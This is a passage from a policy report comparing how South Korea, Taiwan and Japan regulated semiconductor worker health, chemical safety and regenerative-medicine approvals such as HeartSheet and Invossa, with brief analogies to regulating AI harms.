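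The investigators concluded that working conditions had contributed to leukaemia and to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a related cancer, mainly among people who had started before 2010. They acknowledged that they could not identify the substances responsible or how much of them workers had absorbed. SHARPS objected that the study had left out temporary workers, according to GoodElectronics' *Government admits relatedness of fatalities and illnesses in South Korean semiconductor industry*. "It took eleven years to see these findings," said Hwang Sang-gi. *Health Status, Health-Related Factors and Work Environment in Korean Semiconductor Workers* notes that the diseases are rare, so a few cases can change the result, and that chip workers' illnesses may have been more likely to be detected than other people's.

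Better evidence about particular jobs came four years later. Lee, Cho and Shin (2023), in *Lymphohematopoietic cancer mortality among Korean semiconductor manufacturing workers*, matched the personnel records of 65,782 people at one chipmaker with the national register of deaths. Among almost 20,000 female operators, who ran the machines or tested the chips, eight had died of leukaemia by the end of 2015, compared with 2.7 expected at the national rate for women of their ages. The true ratio of actual to expected deaths probably lies between 1.3 and 5.8. Office workers and engineers showed no clear excess.

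Even a threefold risk meant only about five extra deaths in a very large workforce, so a single doctor or the staff of a single factory would have been unlikely to notice it. The excess appeared among operators who had started before 2005. Safer equipment may explain this, but women who started later also had less time to fall ill before the study ended.

Studies from other countries are less worrying. *Semiconductor Work, Leukemia, and Cancer Risk*, which pooled the international research, found no significant link between chip work and cancer. It also warned that the work could not be called safe, because of poor comparison groups and the healthy worker effect. Overall, the Korean studies point to a likely higher risk for women on the older production lines, but they don't show which chemical to ban.

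### How workplace data became a technology secret

Korean employers must regularly measure hazardous substances in their workplaces and report the results to the labour ministry. These reports may be the only record a former worker with cancer has of what was in the air. When families and SHARPS asked for Samsung's reports, the labour ministry decided to release them. Samsung objected that the reports contained trade secrets.

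In February 2018 an appeal court ordered the release of reports on one Samsung plant. Korea's general law on public information protects business secrets, but not information needed to protect people's lives and health. In April 2018 a trade ministry committee found that Samsung's reports contained "national core technology". A government appeals commission then let the company withhold the names of departments and processes, the purpose and monthly volume of each chemical, and the location of each measurement. SHARPS sued and won a partial victory in 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court Partially Rules in Favor of Banollim's Lawsuit*.

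In August 2019, South Korea's parliament amended the industrial technology law (full text in CSET's *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*, 2023). A new Article 9-2 barred public bodies from disclosing information on national core technology unless disclosure was unlikely to harm national security or the economy. Before disclosing anything under that exception, an agency had to consult interested parties, get the consent of the trade minister and the head of the relevant ministry, and put the case to a committee. The trade minister chairs the committee, and an intelligence agency nominates one member. The article contains no exception for health, so officials must decide whether disclosure might harm national security or the economy even when it could protect many people.

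Another new clause made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to use information containing industrial technology for a purpose other than the one it was provided for. A lawyer who lawfully obtains a list of solvents from a court in one worker's compensation case, then shows it to a doctor studying other sick workers, could be prosecuted if the list contains protected technology.

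The bill passed without opposition. According to Open Net Korea's *The Court’s Decision to Dismiss the Constitutional Complaint* (2024), a statement by a coalition of civic groups, members of two parties later said they had not known what was in it. Fifteen lawmakers promised in February 2020 to correct it, but two years later parliament extended similar provisions to a wider group of strategic industries. The Constitutional Court dismissed the coalition's challenge in June 2023 without deciding whether the clauses were fair. It reasoned that Article 9-2 harms nobody until an agency refuses a request, and that the criminal clauses did not apply to the people who had complained. However, it held that information already released under the public information law is no longer secret, which gives campaigners some protection.

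Industry has a serious case for secrecy. The Asia Business Daily reported that an appeal court in one of the disclosure suits accepted that the reports could reveal a plant's layout, its capacity, changes in its output and how far Samsung had automated it. A Chinese rival could use those details to catch up. The court also noted that the measured values and the names of the hazards, the information most directly related to health, could be disclosed.

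This division gives a sick worker less than it seems to. A benzene reading is of little use to her if she can't tell whether it came from her own work station or the other end of the plant. The coalition also objects that the bodies wanting to conceal information effectively decide what counts as core technology. An independent doctor could meet both concerns by reading the full reports under a duty of confidentiality and publishing only the conclusions. The 2019 law instead left the decision with the ministry that promotes the industry.

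Other Korean rules have moved towards openness. Since 2021, companies have needed official approval to hide the name of a hazardous ingredient on a chemical's safety sheet. Kim & Chang's *Legal Newsletter March 2026* (2026) explains that further changes to the workplace safety law in 2026 set rules for publishing accident investigations and for telling workers about hazards before they start work. The labour ministry runs these rules, while the trade ministry runs the technology law.

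### Chemical rules after the Gumi leak

On 27 September 2012, hydrogen fluoride escaped as gas while workers were unloading it at the Hube Global plant in Gumi, a centre of the Korean electronics industry. Factories use the chemical to etch and clean chips and displays. Five people died and thousands sought medical care. The authorities let evacuated villagers return the next day, but many felt ill and left again about a week later. In January 2013, a hydrofluoric acid leak at Samsung's chip plant in Hwaseong killed a maintenance worker.

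Parliament passed two laws that spring, and both took effect in January 2015. The Chemicals Control Act required companies to assess how a leak would affect their neighbours before they opened a plant. It allowed fines of up to 5 per cent of a plant's sales. Lawmakers had first considered 10 per cent of the whole company's sales, but business groups protested. The second law required companies to register chemicals and supply safety data. Lawmakers also passed it in response to another disaster, in which disinfectants for household humidifiers had killed many people.

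The theory predicts this pattern, in which rules tighten within about two years of a visible accident. The leukaemia deaths, which occurred one at a time and had disputed causes, led to no comparable law.

In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride and two other materials that chip and display makers needed. The two countries were in dispute over compensation for Koreans whom Japan had forced to work during the Second World War. Japanese firms dominated supply, so Korean chipmakers had to find or develop substitutes. Within about a month, the Korean government promised to cut the longest wait for some chemical-handling permits from 75 days to 30.

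This is better evidence that competitive pressure loosens rules than most official speeches are, because the shock was sudden and came from outside. But ministers sped up approvals and kept the requirements. The effect on safety depends on how many extra inspectors they hired, because an inspector who must read the same file in less than half the time will probably miss more.

In January 2024 South Korea's parliament raised the threshold at which a company must register a new chemical from 100 kilograms made or imported a year to one tonne, the same as the European Union's. The change took effect in 2025. A company that makes or imports 600 kilograms a year now has to notify the government instead, which requires much less safety data. This matters for chipmakers because their factories use many special chemicals in small amounts.

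The latest proposals are broader. On 23 October 2026 the government presented about 320 rule exemptions for new industrial zones, though it had not counted how many were new. Environmental assessments would be shorter, and a chip complex would take less than five years to develop instead of more than ten. From January, factories could store gases together if they do not react with one another. A trade ministry official defended the haste by recalling that the president had compared the chip race to a blitzkrieg (김, 2026, *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다*). The gas rule may well be reasonable, but the same plan treats long environmental reviews and obsolete paperwork as one problem.

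### The working-hour exemption

Industry has had less success in loosening limits on working hours. Korean law limits the week to 52 hours, including 12 of overtime. Chipmakers wanted a law supporting the industry to exempt their research staff, but lawmakers could not agree on the exemption and left it out. Parliament passed the rest of the law, including subsidies and permit rules, by 199 votes to none on 29 January 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Semiconductor Special Act" Passes National Assembly Plenary Session*.

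The trade minister revived the idea in August for the new industrial zones, but the labour ministry disagreed, according to 이 (2026), in *‘주52시간 특례’ 메가특구법에 넣나… 산업·노동부 신경전*. In October the ruling party introduced one bill with the exemption and promised another without it. The exemption would let researchers whose income is in the top 3 per cent set their own hours by written agreement. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, which has more than a million members, said it could not accept that competitiveness "requires curtailing the rights of workers and citizens" (Jung (2026), in *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions*). Six business groups called the exemption essential in an increasingly fierce global contest and promised to work out health protections, according to 박 (2026), in *경제6단체 "노동특례 빠진 초광역특구법, 매우 유감"*. The bills were still stalled in parliament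 by 23 November, according to Lim (2026), in *Why labor disputes are stalling Korea's regional industrial ambitions*.

Companies had made little use of the existing flexibility. Since March 2025 they had been able to apply for chip researchers to work up to 64 hours a week for three months and up to 60 for another three. In about 18 months they filed 62 applications for extended hours, only four of them for the full six months. Researchers with approval averaged 49.9 hours a week at Samsung and 46.3 at SK hynix, below the ordinary 52-hour limit (The Asia Business Daily, *Calls for Semiconductor Rule Relaxation, but Only 4 Applications Filed*, 2026). The lawmaker who obtained these figures opposes the exemption, and averages can hide a few exhausting weeks before a deadline. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that the 52-hour limit is what holds Korea's chip industry back.

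The exemption concerns well-paid researchers, who face different risks from production-line operators. The rule was protected by a large, organised group that would lose from the change and by a ministry whose job was to listen to that group. The sick workers whose data the 2019 technology law concealed had no such group or ministry to protect them when that bill passed.

### Taiwan: RCA and the science parks

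Taiwan's best-known case of industrial disease occurred at a factory in Taoyuan, where the American company RCA (Radio Corporation of America) made television parts and other electronics from about 1970 to 1992. RCA dumped solvents, including the carcinogen trichloroethylene, and these seeped into the groundwater. Workers drank the water and breathed the vapours. The pollution became public in 1994, after the factory had closed. Many former employees developed cancer.

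RCA workers and their relatives sued in 2004. In 2015 a Taipei court awarded NT$564 million (about US$18 million) to 445 of them. An appeal court raised the total to NT$718 million in 2017 and also held General Electric, which had bought RCA in 1986, responsible. In August 2018 the Supreme Court confirmed more than NT$500 million for 262 plaintiffs and sent the other claims back for rehearing. A second group of more than 1,100 people won about NT$2.3 billion in a lower court in 2019, and appeals followed.

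In the RCA case, Taiwanese judges accepted statistical evidence about groups of workers because nobody could prove which solvent had caused which tumour. This approach was more demanding of companies than the Korean insurance fund's had been. But RCA's owners were foreign and its factory had closed, so the awards, which came decades after the harm, did not threaten any leading Taiwanese company.

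Taiwan's chip industry grew up in science parks, starting in Hsinchu in 1980. The bureaus that run the parks recruit companies and help them obtain land and water, but they also treat and check the companies' wastewater. The environment ministry, however, sets the discharge limits, which cover metals typical of the industry, such as indium and gallium.

The courts tested this arrangement in Houli, in central Taiwan, where farmers feared that a park extension would pollute their water. In January 2010 the Supreme Administrative Court upheld a ruling that cancelled the park's environmental approval. But the environment agency argued that companies already in the park could keep operating, and their factories kept running. The farmers settled with the government in 2014.

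A visible pollution incident had more effect. In 2013 inspectors in Kaohsiung found that Advanced Semiconductor Engineering, a leading Taiwanese chip-packaging company, had released acidic wastewater containing nickel into a river that farmers used for irrigation. The plant was outside the science parks. The law capped an ordinary fine at NT$600,000 (about US$20,000), a small sum for a company of that size. The city halted part of the plant's production. Early in 2015, within about fourteen months of the incident, parliament responded by raising the maximum fine to NT$20 million.

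### Monitoring in Kumamoto and Hokkaido

Japan's new plants are at an earlier stage. A company controlled by TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, began production in Kumamoto at the end of 2024 with large Japanese subsidies. The city of Kumamoto gets all its tap water from underground. Under a prefectural ordinance, large users need permission to pump groundwater and must help replenish it, for example by paying farmers to flood their fields.

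The prefecture also began testing rivers and groundwater before the plant opened, so it could detect later changes. The tests include substances with no legal limit, including some PFAS, long-lasting chemicals that chipmakers use in light-sensitive coatings, among other things. In Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido, the state-backed company Rapidus started a pilot line in April 2025. Its wastewater goes through the city's treatment works to the Chitose River, and local authorities are monitoring water there too.

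Testing before a factory opens could prevent years of argument over which substances were already there. Korean and Taiwanese chip workers had no such testing. But finding an unregulated substance in a river triggers no penalty, so the Japanese authorities would have to persuade the company to act, much as they do with administrative guidance. The binding limit Japan introduced in April 2026 covers only two kinds of PFAS, and only in tap water. The local governments that test the water also competed to attract the plants, so they may be reluctant to press hard. Their tests also don't measure what workers breathe.

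### Punishing leaks and punishing harm

Korea and Taiwan both punish leaks of chip technology severely. In Korea, anyone who leaks national core technology for use abroad faces at least three years in prison. Amendments that took effect in 2025 raised the maximum accompanying fine from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion won (about US$4.4 million), and courts can now award up to five times the damage, according to Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*. When a worker in Korea dies because managers neglected their safety duties, the responsible executive faces at least one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won, and the company can be fined up to 5 billion won.

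The gap between penalties for leaking technology and for fatal safety breaches was wider in Taiwan. In 2022 parliament set a penalty of five to twelve years in prison for passing core technology to foreign powers. That year, an employer whose breach of the safety law killed a worker faced at most three years in prison and a fine of NT$300,000. Prosecutors used the new law in August 2025, when they charged three engineers over secrets from TSMC's most advanced process and asked for fourteen years for one of them.

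These comparisons only partly support the prediction that governments will guard industrial secrets more strictly than public safety. Stealing a design is deliberate, while most employers who harm workers are negligent, and legal systems punish intentional wrongdoing more heavily. Korean courts have also often suspended prison sentences in both kinds of case. The 2019 disclosure rule is stronger evidence because it protected technology by restricting information about possible health dangers.

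### How strict are the rules?

The table judges the rules that protect workers and neighbours, leaving aside the laws on secrecy except where they affect enforcement.

| Dimension | South Korea | Taiwan | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Binding for listed pollutants, otherwise mostly agreements and monitoring |
| Scope | Wide, but with less data on chemicals used in small amounts | Wide, with discharge limits designed for the industry | Misses some of the newer chemicals |
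| Timing | Checks before a plant opens, but slow recognition of disease | Review before construction, though factories outlasted a cancelled approval | Testing began before production |
| Sanctions | Serious for accidents, hard to apply to slow diseases | Small fines for pollution until 2015, much larger since | Real for breaking legal limits, none for unregulated substances |
| Independence | Mixed: separate labour and environment ministries, but the trade ministry influences disclosure | Mixed: park bureaus recruit companies and check them | Mixed: local governments recruit plants and monitor them |
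| Actual enforcement | Stronger after accidents than for disease | Uneven, with courts often acting decades late | Too early to judge at the new plants |

The rules are strictest for sudden accidents that neighbours can see and weakest for slow diseases among workers, where the company holds the evidence. Competitiveness helps explain why Korea made that evidence harder to obtain after the dispute had shown how much it mattered. It does not explain all of the difference in strictness, since slow diseases are hard to regulate in any industry.

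Researchers could identify chip workers, but they will not be able to identify many of the people harmed by AI. Samsung's sick workers knew their employer and could find former coworkers. Lee and colleagues could match names in personnel files with death certificates. A person wrongly refused a loan by an AI system may never learn that a computer made the decision, and has no obvious way to find the others it refused.

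The delay between cause and harm will also differ. Leukaemia can take years to appear, and by then a factory may have changed its chemicals and equipment several times. Some AI failures cause immediate harm, such as a car crash, which makes a quick legal response more likely. Slower harms could raise the same difficulty as in chip manufacturing, because a company may have replaced the model before anyone studies its effects.

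Samsung and TSMC make most of their chips at home, where governments can enter the factory, demand records and stop production. Many of the leading AI models come from American and Chinese companies whose records and engineers are abroad. Korean or Japanese officials have less reason to protect those companies' secrets, but also less power to obtain them. They would have more power over a domestic AI champion, but also the motive for secrecy that shaped Korea's technology law.

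## The record in biotechnology and regenerative medicine

Governments require more proof before a product can be sold in medicine than in almost any other industry. A company has to show that a drug is reasonably safe and that it works, usually in large trials that take years. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan have all tried to build a biotechnology industry since the early 1980s, and a government that wants the industry to grow quickly has a motive to ask for less proof. The pressure to lower the standard has been greatest in regenerative medicine, which repairs or replaces damaged tissue, often with living cells.

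### Betting on long shots

In *Betting on Biotech* (2011), the political scientist Joseph Wong argued that the developmental state's old methods worked poorly in biotechnology because the science was so uncertain. With no proven industry to copy, governments in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore ended up investing in ventures that were unlikely to succeed. Wong (2012) warned that such bets are economically costly and can be politically "disastrous". Few products succeed, and most backers lose the will to continue before their investments can pay off.

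Uncertainty also means that officials cannot quickly tell whether their support is working. A Korean ministry could see from export sales within a few years whether a firm had used its loans well, but it can take more than a decade to learn whether a cell therapy helps patients. Officials who need results sooner may be tempted to count approvals as successes, even though an approval shows only that they have allowed a company to sell a product.

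### Regulators built after scandals

Japan's drug regulator is fairly strong today largely because earlier regulation failed badly. The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Its German maker withdrew it in November 1961, but Japanese sales continued until September 1962. Clioquinol, a drug for intestinal infections, damaged the nerves of about 10,000 people before the government halted sales in 1970. In 1979 parliament amended the drug law to require proof of safety and efficacy, and created a fund to compensate people who suffered serious side effects.

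A third disaster led the health ministry to reorganise drug regulation. In the 1980s, blood products contaminated with HIV infected about 1,400 people in Japan, most of them haemophiliacs. In 1997, after lawsuits and prosecutions, the ministry moved promotion of the drug industry out of the bureau responsible for drug safety and set up a separate centre to review new medicines. That centre became part of the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) in 2004. Japan had begun to undo the dual mandate in medicine fourteen years before the Fukushima accident exposed the same problem in nuclear power.

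The new agency soon faced complaints that it was too slow. In the mid-2000s, new drugs reached Japanese patients about two and a half years later than they reached American patients. The government responded by more than doubling the number of reviewers, and reviews became much faster. It did not lower the standard of evidence for companies, which suggests that a government worried about competitiveness can sometimes speed up reviews by paying for more staff.

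PMDA's independence has limits. It reviews the evidence, but the health minister makes the final decision, and fees from the companies it reviews fund much of its work. The ministry still promotes the drug industry through another bureau.

### How conditional approval works in Japan

In 2013 Japan's parliament made an exception to the usual approval rules for medical products, covering gene therapies and products made from living cells. From November 2014, these products could receive conditional approval, which let companies sell them on early evidence and required proof of benefit later. Defenders of the change reasoned that living cells vary from patient to patient, so a company would need many years to collect enough comparable cases for an ordinary trial.

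In Japan, a company starts with a small trial, which need not have a control group, to show that the product is acceptably safe and probably works. PMDA reviews the data, and the minister can then approve the product for up to seven years, according to *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval of regenerative medicine*. The company sells the product while it collects data on the patients who receive it. Before the approval expires, it must apply again with better evidence or stop selling.

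Japan's national health insurance can cover a conditionally approved product from the start. Most working-age patients pay 30 per cent of their medical bills, up to a monthly ceiling, and insurance pays the rest from premiums and taxes. In an ordinary drug trial, the company usually supplies the treatment free. *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand* concludes that patients who buy a conditionally approved product partly subsidise its development. South Korea's insurer was a more effective check on unproven products. By 2019 it had agreed to cover only one of the country's first four stem cell products, because of doubts about whether the others worked.

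Japan has also had a conditional approval route for ordinary drugs since 2017, but it is narrower than the route for cell therapies, which qualify largely because of what they are made of. *Flexible and Expedited Regulatory Review Processes for Innovative Medicines* lists the requirements for drugs: the illness must be serious, a confirmatory trial must be difficult or very slow, and early trials must already show that the drug works.

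### HeartSheet, Collategene and Stemirac

By November 2024, the Japanese government had approved 21 regenerative products, 17 of them through the regular route. *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) examines the four that had received conditional approval.

| Product | Illness | Main evidence at approval | Status in November 2024 |
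|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSheet (2015) | Severe heart failure | 7 patients, no control group: none improved | Withdrawn |
| Stemirac (2018) | Spinal cord injury | 13 patients, no control group: 12 improved | Still conditional |
| Collategene (2019) | Blocked leg arteries | 40 patients, with a placebo group: 19 of 27 treated patients improved, against 4 of 13 others | Withdrawn |
| Delytact (2021) | Brain cancer | 13 patients, no control group: 12 alive after a year | Still conditional |

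HeartSheet had by far the weakest evidence. The medical device company Terumo developed it with Osaka University. Doctors took muscle from a patient's leg, a laboratory grew the cells into thin sheets, and surgeons opened the chest and laid the sheets on the heart. In a trial of seven patients, researchers measured how much blood the heart's main pumping chamber pushed out at each beat, before the operation and 26 weeks after it. The amount was about the same in five patients and lower in the other two. The trial was also too small to establish safety. Even if a treatment seriously harmed one patient in ten, there would be a 48 per cent chance that none of the seven would be seriously harmed.

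The ministry gave Terumo five years to collect data on 60 patients treated with HeartSheet and 120 similar patients who did not receive it. Halfway through that period, fewer than ten patients had joined. A company has less reason to hurry once its product is on sale, and patients have little reason to join a trial that might withhold a treatment they can buy. The ministry extended the deadline by three years. Terumo then submitted data on 49 treated patients and 102 others, which did not show that HeartSheet delayed death from heart disease or made the heart pump better.

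In July 2024 the ministry refused full approval, and Terumo stopped selling HeartSheet the next day, almost nine years after the first approval. Each treatment cost 14.76 million yen (about US$99,000). At that price, treating 49 patients would have cost about 720 million yen.

Hakariya and colleagues think the last step worked as intended, because the ministry judged the final evidence fairly and refused the product. They object to the first step. They recommend that companies begin the confirmatory trial before receiving conditional approval, as American regulators have begun to require for some drugs. This would make it harder for companies to delay the trial while earning money from the product.

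The evidence for Collategene was much better. If the treatment did nothing, a difference that large in its favour would appear by chance in only about one in fifty trials. But the post-approval study failed to confirm the benefit, and the sponsor withdrew Collategene in 2024. Even careful regulators can therefore be wrong about a small trial, so a short, firm deadline matters more.

Stemirac is harder to judge because its trial had no control group. Twelve of the 13 patients improved by at least one grade on a five-grade scale of spinal injury within about seven months, but many people regain some function in the months after such an injury, so nobody can tell how much the cells contributed. The insurance system agreed to pay nearly 15 million yen for each course of treatment.

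### The iPS products of 2026

In March 2026 Japan gave conditional approval to Amchepry, a treatment for Parkinson's disease (Jackon, 2026, *Japan grants conditional, limited approval to a stem cell-based therapy for Parkinson’s*). Parkinson's kills brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical people need to control their movements. Amchepry replaces these cells with ones made from induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, which are ordinary adult cells reprogrammed so that they can turn into almost any type of cell. The Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for discovering how to do this, so the technology is a matter of national pride as well as industrial policy.

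The main trial at Kyoto University treated seven patients. Researchers could assess the effect on movement in six, and four of those moved better two years later when tested without their usual medication. The lack of a comparison group is a serious limitation because Parkinson's patients often improve for a time when they expect a treatment to work. The first patient after the approval had the operation in early October and was back at work by the end of the month, according to News On Japan's *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital*. Her quick recovery suggests that the surgery went well, but it is too early to judge the effect of the cells.

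The second iPS product, a heart sheet from the start-up Cuorips, also has conditional approval. The Osaka group behind HeartSheet tested it in eight patients. The new sheets contain heart muscle cells, while HeartSheet used cells from the leg, so a benefit is more plausible this time. On 29 September surgeons attached three sheets to the heart of a woman in her fifties (News On Japan, *World’s First iPS Cell Heart Surgery Performed in Osaka*).

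The ministry changed its practice somewhat before these decisions. In March 2024, almost ten years after the system began, it issued the first detailed guidance on which products qualify and how companies should plan the later study of benefit, according to *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy*. But it still accepted trials about as small as HeartSheet's. The new approvals may turn out better because the science is better, and they will test whether the ministry can enforce its deadlines when the product is famous. The goal of building an industry remains. 塚崎 (2026), in *〈iPS細胞製品が保険適用〉日本が再生医療を｢産業化｣するために不可欠なこと*, asks what Japan must learn from HeartSheet to "industrialise" regenerative medicine.

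### Did countries loosen their rules to compete?

In *Downgrading of regulation in regenerative medicine*, Sipp and Sleeboom-Faulkner (2019) argue that competition between countries lowered the standard of proof. South Korea approved three stem cell products in 2011 and 2012, the first in the world, and a fourth in 2014. Foreign scientists doubted the evidence, but Japanese industry saw a rival getting ahead. In November 2012 an industry group told a Japanese cabinet committee that South Korea had approved five times as many cell products as Japan since 2010. A research institute of Japan's trade and industry ministry, METI, had reported that Japan led in research while South Korea was better at commercialising it, and blamed the difference on regulation. Japan's parliament created conditional approval in 2013.

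Before the rule was loosened, its critics blamed it for a competitive gap with a named rival. This is much stronger evidence that competitiveness influenced the change than a slogan about leadership would be. Success was also measured by the number of approvals, which doesn't show whether patients got better.

There were other influences, though. Sipp and Sleeboom-Faulkner trace some of the ideas to *Free to Choose Medicine*, a proposal from the Heartland Institute, an American free-market group, to let companies sell a drug while middle-stage trials are still under way. A Japanese campaigner for lower taxes translated an early version and used it to lobby politicians. By June 2012, Japan's society for regenerative medicine was also demanding faster approvals, and Yamanaka's Nobel Prize that October raised expectations further.

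The evidence that Japan's law then loosened rules elsewhere is more mixed. India's regulator cited the Japanese model when it gave a stem cell product conditional approval in 2015. In Britain, an expert group warned in 2014 that Japan's law put Britain at a disadvantage. In the United States, campaigners used Japan as an argument, but a bill to allow sales after middle-stage trials died in committee. Congress instead created a designation that speeds up the review of promising cell therapies, without lowering its standard to Japan's. By August 2019, the American regulator had not approved any stem cell product.

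A race to the bottom is nevertheless more plausible here than for pollution rules, because a biotechnology company can choose where to run its first trial and make its first sale, while a manufacturer can't cheaply move a steelworks. Sipp and Sleeboom-Faulkner report that many joint ventures applied to start trials in Japan after the law changed. In 2020, Europe's scientific academies warned that some regulators had become more permissive amid "stark competition on the global medicine and healthcare market", according to the Council of Finnish Academies' *European academies on regenerative medicine*.

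A second Japanese law from 2014 covers cell treatments that hospitals and clinics provide but that have not been approved as products. *Brief summary of the regulatory frameworks of regenerative medicine therapies* explains that certified committees review these treatments. Private clinics sell many of them with little evidence of benefit. In October 2024 the health ministry ordered a Tokyo clinic to stop treatment after two patients developed serious infections. But the clinics attracted patients from South Korea and Taiwan, and supporters of looser rules in both countries cited this as a reason to allow similar treatments at home.

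### Patients without alternatives

Supporters of early access reply that some patients will die or become disabled before a large trial can finish. Terumo tested HeartSheet on people whose only effective treatment was a heart transplant, and donor hearts are scarce in Japan. *Characteristics of Medical Products Comprising Human Cells, Genes, or Tissues* quotes a PMDA officer who wrote, as a personal opinion, that HeartSheet had "a certain effect" on severe heart failure that drugs could not control. If such hearts usually get worse, five patients whose hearts stayed the same might have benefited.

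That is a reasonable argument for testing HeartSheet, but the test needs a comparison group to show what would have happened to similar patients without the treatment. When the comparison finally came, it showed no benefit. An ineffective treatment can also leave very ill patients worse off. HeartSheet involved major surgery, and people with a short time to live may prefer not to spend weeks of it in hospital.

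A government can also let companies supply an experimental treatment free, or at cost, to desperate patients who can't join a trial, without allowing early sales. A company then has less reason to delay the trial, because it earns a profit only by completing it. This would be less attractive to small companies, which need income or investors to pay for the research. Patients' needs therefore justify early access, but the case for early sales depends much more on building an industry.

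### Hwang Woo-suk and the clause that fitted him

South Korea's first major scandal in stem cell research involved Hwang Woo-suk, a scientist at Seoul National University and a national hero. In 2004 and 2005 he reported in the journal *Science* that his team had cloned human embryos and obtained stem cells from them, including eleven lines matched to individual patients. The government named him the country's first "Supreme Scientist" and gave him large research grants. In January 2006 a university committee found that he had fabricated the results and had no patient-matched cells.

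South Korea's Bioethics and Safety Act, which took effect in January 2005, already covered this research. It banned the trade in human eggs and the cloning of babies, and allowed research on cloned embryos only with official permission. But a supplementary clause let scientists continue such research with the health minister's approval if they had done it for at least three years and had published on it at least once. Critics noted that hardly anyone but Hwang met these conditions. Seven government ministers sat on the national bioethics committee.

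Hwang's team had used more than 2,000 eggs from over 100 women. Some were paid, and two were junior researchers in his laboratory. Journalists at the broadcaster MBC uncovered the story after a tip from a former team member. Viewers were furious with MBC rather than Hwang, and advertisers abandoned the programme. Public pressure does not always favour strict rules, at least while people still believe in the national champion.

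In 2008 parliament tightened the rules on egg donation, and the ministry refused Hwang a new research licence. In 2014 the Supreme Court upheld his suspended 18-month sentence for embezzling research money and breaking the ban on trading in eggs. The bioethics law was therefore enforceable, but the authorities used it against Hwang only after he had lost his reputation.

### Invossa

In July 2017 South Korea approved Invossa, which its maker, Kolon Life Science, presented as the world's first gene therapy for knee arthritis. The government had supported its development with 8.2 billion won (about US$7 million), according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Rules "Unjust to Reclaim Inbosa Research Support Funds"*. One of the therapy's two components was supposed to contain modified cartilage cells, but in March 2019 tests for the American market showed that it contained kidney-derived cells,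 which can form tumours.

By then more than 3,700 patients had received injections, The Asia Business Daily reported. The Ministry of Food and Drug Safety revoked the licence in 2019 and began long-term monitoring of the patients. It acted quickly once Kolon told it about the cells, but it had missed the mistake in its own review. A genetic test comparing the cells with their supposed source would have revealed the error.

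The courts did not find that Kolon's executives had deliberately deceived the regulator. In February 2026 an appeal court acquitted the group's honorary chairman, Lee Woong-yeol, and concluded that the mix-up was due to negligence. Prosecutors then decided not to appeal, as Financial News' *Prosecution will not appeal acquittal of Kolon honorary chairman Lee Woong-yeol* (2026) reports. In June the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals of two other executives on charges of submitting false data. One of them still had to pay a 10 million won fine for treating ministry officials to meals and indoor golf.

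The trial court acquitted two Kolon Life Science executives of obstructing officials partly because the ministry had not checked the material carefully enough (Choi, 2026, *Supreme Court acquits Kolon Life Science executives over Invossa false-data charges*). A weak review can thus protect a company later, because prosecutors find it harder to prove that false data deceived officials who barely examined it.

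Kolon has done worse in other courts, though it won its case against repaying government research money. Judges upheld the loss of the licence in 2021 and 2024, and Kolon's final appeal was still before the Supreme Court in July 2026. That month a Seoul court ruled in favour of 139 patients, but Kolon appealed, which delayed their payment. Kim (2026), in *Invossa still mired in legal battles 7 years after license revocation*, counts 55 lawsuits with claims of about 104 billion won, most of which have not had a first ruling.

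A second ruling in July awarded about 664 million won to 18 patients and relatives. Song (2026), in *Patients Treated with Inbosa Partially Win First-Instance Lawsuit*, reports that the judges thought the companies and Lee knew of Invossa's defects when they sold it. The criminal courts had not found enough proof of this, but a civil claim requires less proof than a conviction.

American trials revealed in 2019 that Invossa contained the wrong cells, and in July 2026 a large American trial found that it did not reduce knee pain or improve movement. South Korean patients had paid for the treatment for more than a year before anyone discovered what it contained. Stricter checks in an export market did more to protect them than their own regulator did, as the California effect would predict, although the protection came late and by accident.

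### South Korea's 2019 law and its loosening

In August 2019, with the Invossa scandal still in the news, South Korea's parliament passed a law on the "safety of and support for" advanced regenerative medicine. Civic groups opposed it and warned of a second Invossa. The law offers cell and gene products faster review and conditional approval. It also lets hospitals run clinical research with cells not approved as products, once a committee has reviewed the plan. In return, it requires businesses that handle human cells to be licensed and some patients to be monitored long term.

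The theory of accidents explains only part of this. Parliament tightened controls on the origin of cells, which was the problem at Kolon, but also made it easier for products to reach the market. The timing was partly a coincidence, because supporters had been promoting the bill before anyone knew about the problem with Kolon's cells. Still, the scandal, which involved thousands of patients, delayed the bill by only a few months.

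The law originally limited hospitals to research on patients with serious, rare or incurable illnesses, and did not let them sell the treatments. An amendment that took effect in February 2025 opened the research to patients with any illness. Hospitals may now also charge people with serious, rare or incurable conditions for treatments that such research has tested, if a committee approves. Supporters of the amendment pointed to the thousands of Koreans who went to Japan for stem cell injections each year, which helped persuade South Korea to loosen its rules. Japan had loosened its own rules earlier, partly because of South Korea's early approvals.

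The amendment may still protect some patients. A Korean hospital that has a committee and must report side effects is probably safer than a foreign clinic that sends people home the next day. Whether the amendment does more good than harm depends on how much evidence the committee requires, because many more people will buy a treatment at home than would fly abroad for it.

### Taiwan's two laws and the Medigen vaccine

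In 2018 Taiwan's health ministry allowed hospitals to offer several treatments using patients' own cells. In June 2024 parliament passed two broader laws, one for treatments in hospitals and one for products. A company can get a temporary licence for a cell or gene product after a mid-stage trial that shows safety and preliminary benefit. The licence is available only for illnesses that threaten life or cause severe disability, lasts at most five years and cannot be renewed.

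Taiwan's rules are stricter than Japan's on paper. HeartSheet treated a life-threatening disease, but data from seven patients would probably not have satisfied a regulator looking for preliminary evidence of benefit. Terumo would not have received a three-year extension. The laws are too new to know whether Taiwanese officials will enforce the deadline against a well-known local company.

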